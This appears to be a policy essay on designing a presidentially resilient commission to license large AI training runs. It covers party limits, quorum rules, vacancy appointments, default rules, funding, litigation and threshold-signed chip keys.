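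The Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting systems and maintains the federal voter registration form, had no such protection because the president had little use for it. No party may hold more than two of its four seats. On 9 July 2026, ten days after *Slaughter*, Trump dismissed its two Democrats. The last Republican resigned, and the fourth seat was already empty. NHPR's *President Trump cleans house at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission* (2026) quotes a White House official who cited the ruling as authority for the dismissals.

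KIRO 7's *Donald Trump ousts election commission members* reports that the Election Assistance Commission had refused Trump's demand to require proof of citizenship on the registration form. Trump removed the members who had refused by emptying the commission, but he did not get the new form, because a commission without members cannot change it. Nair's *Trump removes Election Assistance Commission members* reports that the commission also cannot certify voting equipment until the Senate confirms new members. If a compute commission had a fixed quorum, a president could disable it in the same way but could not use its powers.

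Senate confirmation limits a president only when he wants to fill seats. A Senate that his party controls may confirm whomever he chooses. A hostile Senate can refuse his nominees and keep the commission short of a quorum, which would stop all new licences without a new law. Congress could also require confirmation for the official who holds the cryptographic keys, since the Constitution allows it for inferior officers. That would make it harder to install a loyal replacement, but it would not prevent the president from dismissing the official.

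### What party limits do

A party limit could easily be a formality, because a Republican president might fill the Democratic seats with conservative Democrats, or a Democratic president might fill the Republican seats with liberal Republicans. To find out how often this happened, Feinstein and Hemel used campaign donations to estimate the political views of 578 people appointed to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014.

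Until the early 1990s, presidents often chose members of the other party who were fairly close to their own views. From the Clinton presidency onwards, cross-party appointees differed much more from the president who appointed them. Feinstein and Hemel think the main reason is that the parties had sorted themselves by ideology, leaving few conservative Democrats or liberal Republicans to appoint. They found no sign that the limits worked better when the other party controlled the Senate. Feinstein and Hemel also examined 216 cross-party vacancies and found that presidents used the loophole of appointing independents for only seven of them.

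Donations are an imperfect measure of someone's views, and the data end in 2014, when presidents still generally respected removal protection. Trump followed the older practice at first. Feinstein and Hemel note in *Partisan Balance Requirements From Carter to Obama (and Trump)* that in his first term he nominated Richard Glick, a lawyer for the Senate's Democrats, to the federal energy commission. But when a reporter asked in 2025 whether Trump would appoint Democrats to independent commissions, his press secretary answered "No" (The Washington Times, 2025).

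That policy is probably legal. As Notice & Comment points out, the statutes limit how many seats one party may hold but do not reserve any for the other.

Party limits even help a new president in one respect, because he inherits at most three opponents on a five-member commission and his party can get a majority as soon as one of their seats falls vacant. Feinstein and Hemel cite a study by Neal Devins and David Lewis of twelve such agencies from 1921 to 2005. It found that after the White House changed parties, the new president's party had a majority after 13 to 14 months on average, but it took 26 months for most of the members to be his own appointees. The four-vote rule therefore matters more with a party limit, since it stops that early majority from approving runs alone.

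### Requiring both parties to be present

Todd Phillips, who co-wrote *Commission Quorums*, wants Congress to require members of both parties for a quorum. This would in effect reserve a seat for the second party, rather than only limit how many seats the first can hold. If a president dismissed the last Democrat on a commission, the commission could not act until the Senate confirmed another. In The Bulwark's *The Supreme Court Broke Independent Agencies*, Phillips suggested trying the rule first in the CLARITY Act, a bill on cryptocurrency markets.

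A bipartisan quorum seems worth having, mainly because a minority commissioner could warn the public. The president could still look for a Democrat who would do as he asked, and dismiss one who did not. But a minority commissioner would see the applications and could reveal that a company friendly to the president had skipped its safety tests. Dismissing her the next day would not make that information secret again.

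No court has decided whether party limits are constitutional. Two lawsuits in the 1990s challenged the limit at the Federal Election Commission, but the courts did not answer the question because nobody could show that the president would otherwise have appointed different people. The Justice Department argued in 1989 that party limits violate the president's appointment power, since the Constitution gives only the Senate a check on his choices.

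*Slaughter* may have weakened one objection to party limits while strengthening another. Some scholars whom Feinstein and Hemel discuss objected to combining a party limit with for-cause protection, because a president could then neither choose sympathetic commissioners nor remove hostile ones. If he can dismiss them at will, that problem mostly disappears. But the Supreme Court also wrote that Congress may not "saddle" a president with officers "with whom he cannot work". Under Phillips's quorum, he would have to work with an opponent or do without the commission.

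Phillips thinks his proposal would survive a court challenge because it does not protect anyone's job. He may be right, but a court could see the threat of paralysis as an indirect limit on removal. An ordinary party limit looks safer, partly because such limits have existed since the 1880s, although the *Slaughter* majority was not persuaded by long practice. The four-vote rule should be in a separate clause so that it can remain in force if a court strikes down the party rules.

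### Filling seats without the Senate

Requiring a fixed number of votes would protect a commission much less if a president could install temporary members. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act lets a president name acting officials to many senior posts, but 5 U.S.C. 3349c excludes most members of multimember commissions. Bednar and Phillips mention only a few exceptions, mainly for people who sit on a board because they hold another office.

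The exclusion has not always kept acting members out. The Export-Import Bank, which helps finance American exports, lost its quorum when several directors' terms ended on 20 January 2025. It regained the quorum on 28 February and credited "acting appointments" in its press release. A compute statute should therefore allow only members whom the Senate has confirmed to the commission to vote or count towards the quorum.

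The commission's protection also depends on where Congress puts it. The general exclusion from acting appointments covers commissions that run an independent establishment or a government corporation. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission is inside the Energy Department, and Congress excluded its members by name. If Congress put a compute commission inside a department without excluding its members by name, the president might be able to fill it with acting members.

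The Constitution lets the president fill vacancies while the Senate is in recess, so a statute cannot abolish recess appointments. The appointee can stay until the end of the Senate's next session, which can be more than a year away, long enough to approve a training run and see it finished. In *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), however, the Supreme Court ruled that a recess of less than ten days is presumptively too short. It also ruled that very brief sessions count as sessions if the Senate can do business during them, and it invalidated three of President Obama's appointments to the labor board.

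The Senate can prevent recess appointments by meeting for a few minutes every three days. A Senate that supports the president could instead allow them by recessing for two weeks. If the House and the Senate disagree about when to adjourn, the Constitution lets the president adjourn both. Using that power to get a training run approved would be drastic, and it would not work if the same opposition party controlled both chambers and they kept agreeing on when to adjourn.

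### What happens when the commission cannot decide

Suppose a commission has five members, no more than three from one party, and needs four votes to approve a run. The president then dismisses two members. The remaining three can meet if three is a quorum, but they cannot approve a run even if they all agree. No run can go ahead if the law treats a failure to decide as refusal, but if the law treats it as consent, the commission loses its veto and a company that expects a refusal can wait until its run is allowed.

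If the main danger is a reckless run, the commission's silence should mean refusal. But that rule would let a president stop his rivals just by leaving two seats empty. Commissions can go a long time without a quorum. Bednar and Phillips list 15 that lacked one for at least a month between January and early October 2025, including the tax service's oversight board, which had lacked one since 2013.

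A blanket refusal would also stop the president's friends, but he could wait until the commission had approved a friendly company's run and then dismiss two members. That company would keep its licence while everyone else waited. Congress could suspend every licence when the commission can no longer act, but the president could then stop a rival's approved run halfway through by dismissing the same two members, so it seems better to let approved runs finish.

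A more selective default rule could reduce the advantage of going first:

- If the commission cannot act for 60 days, a developer may start a run that is no larger than one the commission has already approved for someone else, provided it meets the same safety conditions.
- Anything larger stays forbidden until the commission can vote.

Rivals could then catch up with the president's friend, but nobody could exceed the largest approved run. One weakness of the rule is that two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ greatly in what they can do. A model trained on biological data, for example, may be more dangerous than a general chatbot. The safety conditions would have to account for such differences.

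The statute could also let an applicant go to court when the commission cannot act. Judges could not make policy for the commission, so the statute would need definite safety tests for them to apply. It should also let outsiders oppose the application. Otherwise the president's attorney general could concede cases brought by the president's friends while contesting those brought by rivals.

The statute would have to open that route explicitly. The Merit Systems Protection Board had no quorum from 2017 to 2022, yet a federal appeals court made dismissed employees take their cases to the board first, calling the missing quorum a "temporary circumstance". Bednar and Phillips want courts to relax this requirement when an agency cannot act, but a developer whose run is going out of date could not rely on courts to do so.

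In June 2026, Bednar and Phillips also argued that a president may not dismiss members if this would leave the commission without a quorum, because he has a constitutional duty to see that the laws are carried out. *Slaughter* makes that argument harder to win, since Roberts accepted that a president may remove some members of a body and answer for the rest. Even if a court agreed with the argument, it would need a remedy, and it is hard to imagine a judge choosing the president's nominees for him.

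### Money that the chair can refuse

A levy on large data centres would protect the commission from budget cuts. It would also pay the commission's engineers while seats were empty, so they could continue inspections and have applications ready for a vote. The statute would have to exempt the levy money from the budget office's control over when agencies may spend.

But a separate source of money does not help if the person in charge declines to use it. In February 2025 Russell Vought, the acting director of the consumer bureau, told the Federal Reserve, which funds the bureau, that it needed no money for the next quarter. A president could get a similar result by choosing a compliant chair for a compute commission. To prevent this, the law should send the levy to the commission automatically and set a minimum for inspections, though the president could still tell the chair to spend the money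 badly.

### Enforcing a refusal against the government

Suppose the commission refuses the Army a licence, under a statute that covers government runs, and the Army starts the run anyway. The commission could try to sue the Army, but even if it had its own lawyers, the president could dismiss the members who authorized the suit. A judge might also doubt that two agencies under the same president have a real dispute.

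Someone outside the government would have a better chance. The Administrative Procedure Act already lets people harmed by an unlawful agency action ask a court to stop it. A rival developer that lost business because of the run might qualify. Someone who only feared the model probably would not, because federal courts require a concrete injury. If the run were classified, people could sue only if they found out about it.

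When a company trains the model for the Army, Congress could let an injured rival sue the company for damages and provide that a government contract is no defence. The president's power to pardon federal crimes does not extend to damages owed to a private competitor. The prospect of damages might make the company refuse the contract.

If Congress barred spending on unlicensed runs, it could have the Government Accountability Office check the accounts. The president cannot dismiss the head of that office, and reporting to Congress fits the kind of work that independent bodies can still do under *Slaughter*. The auditors could reveal an illegal run if they got access to the records, but they could not stop it.

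### Who holds the key when the members change

A working lock on the chips in government data centres could stop the Army's run without a lawsuit. But whoever controlled the key that signs the commission's approvals could override its vote. If the commission kept a single key in an office under the chair, the president could have a compliant chair sign for a run that the other members had refused.

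Dividing the key among the five members would build the four-vote rule into the hardware. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the point where *x* = 0 on a randomly chosen cubic curve. Each member gets a different point on the curve. Four points determine a cubic curve, so any four members can work out the key. Three points are compatible with every possible key, so three members learn nothing about it. Newer methods let four members produce a signature without ever putting the key together in one place.

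A dismissed commissioner still knows her point, so two dismissed members could join two sitting ones and sign for a run that the commission had no legal power to approve. The members can prevent that by moving to a new curve, whose points do not work with the old ones, but at least four of the original holders have to take part, and only three are still in office after two dismissals.

The chips therefore need a way to accept a new commission's key, probably a master key that certifies it. Whoever holds the master key could certify a false commission and bypass both the vote and the Senate, so neither the chair nor a department should hold it. Congress could divide it among several custodians, such as a court clerk, the government's auditors and a technical standards body. Their only task would be to register a new member after the Senate had confirmed her and the president had appointed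 her, and to cancel a member's share when she left.

Even this might be unconstitutional. In the 1986 decision that Roberts quoted on the meaning of executing the law, the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress could remove may not carry out the laws. The case was about the head of the Government Accountability Office, whom Congress had let determine cuts in federal spending. Custodians who only checked public records would use much less judgment than he did, so their role would be easier to defend, but no court has considered an arrangement like this.

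Each signature should cover one run, up to a stated number of operations, and last long enough for the run to finish. Otherwise a president could halt a rival's approved run by dismissing members before the signature was renewed. The chips should also accept a signature only if it appears in a public log with the commissioners' votes. For secret military runs, the log could show the votes and the size of the run without describing the model. If four compliant members approved a dangerous run, the chips would still accept the signature, but Congress would at least know that the run had begun.
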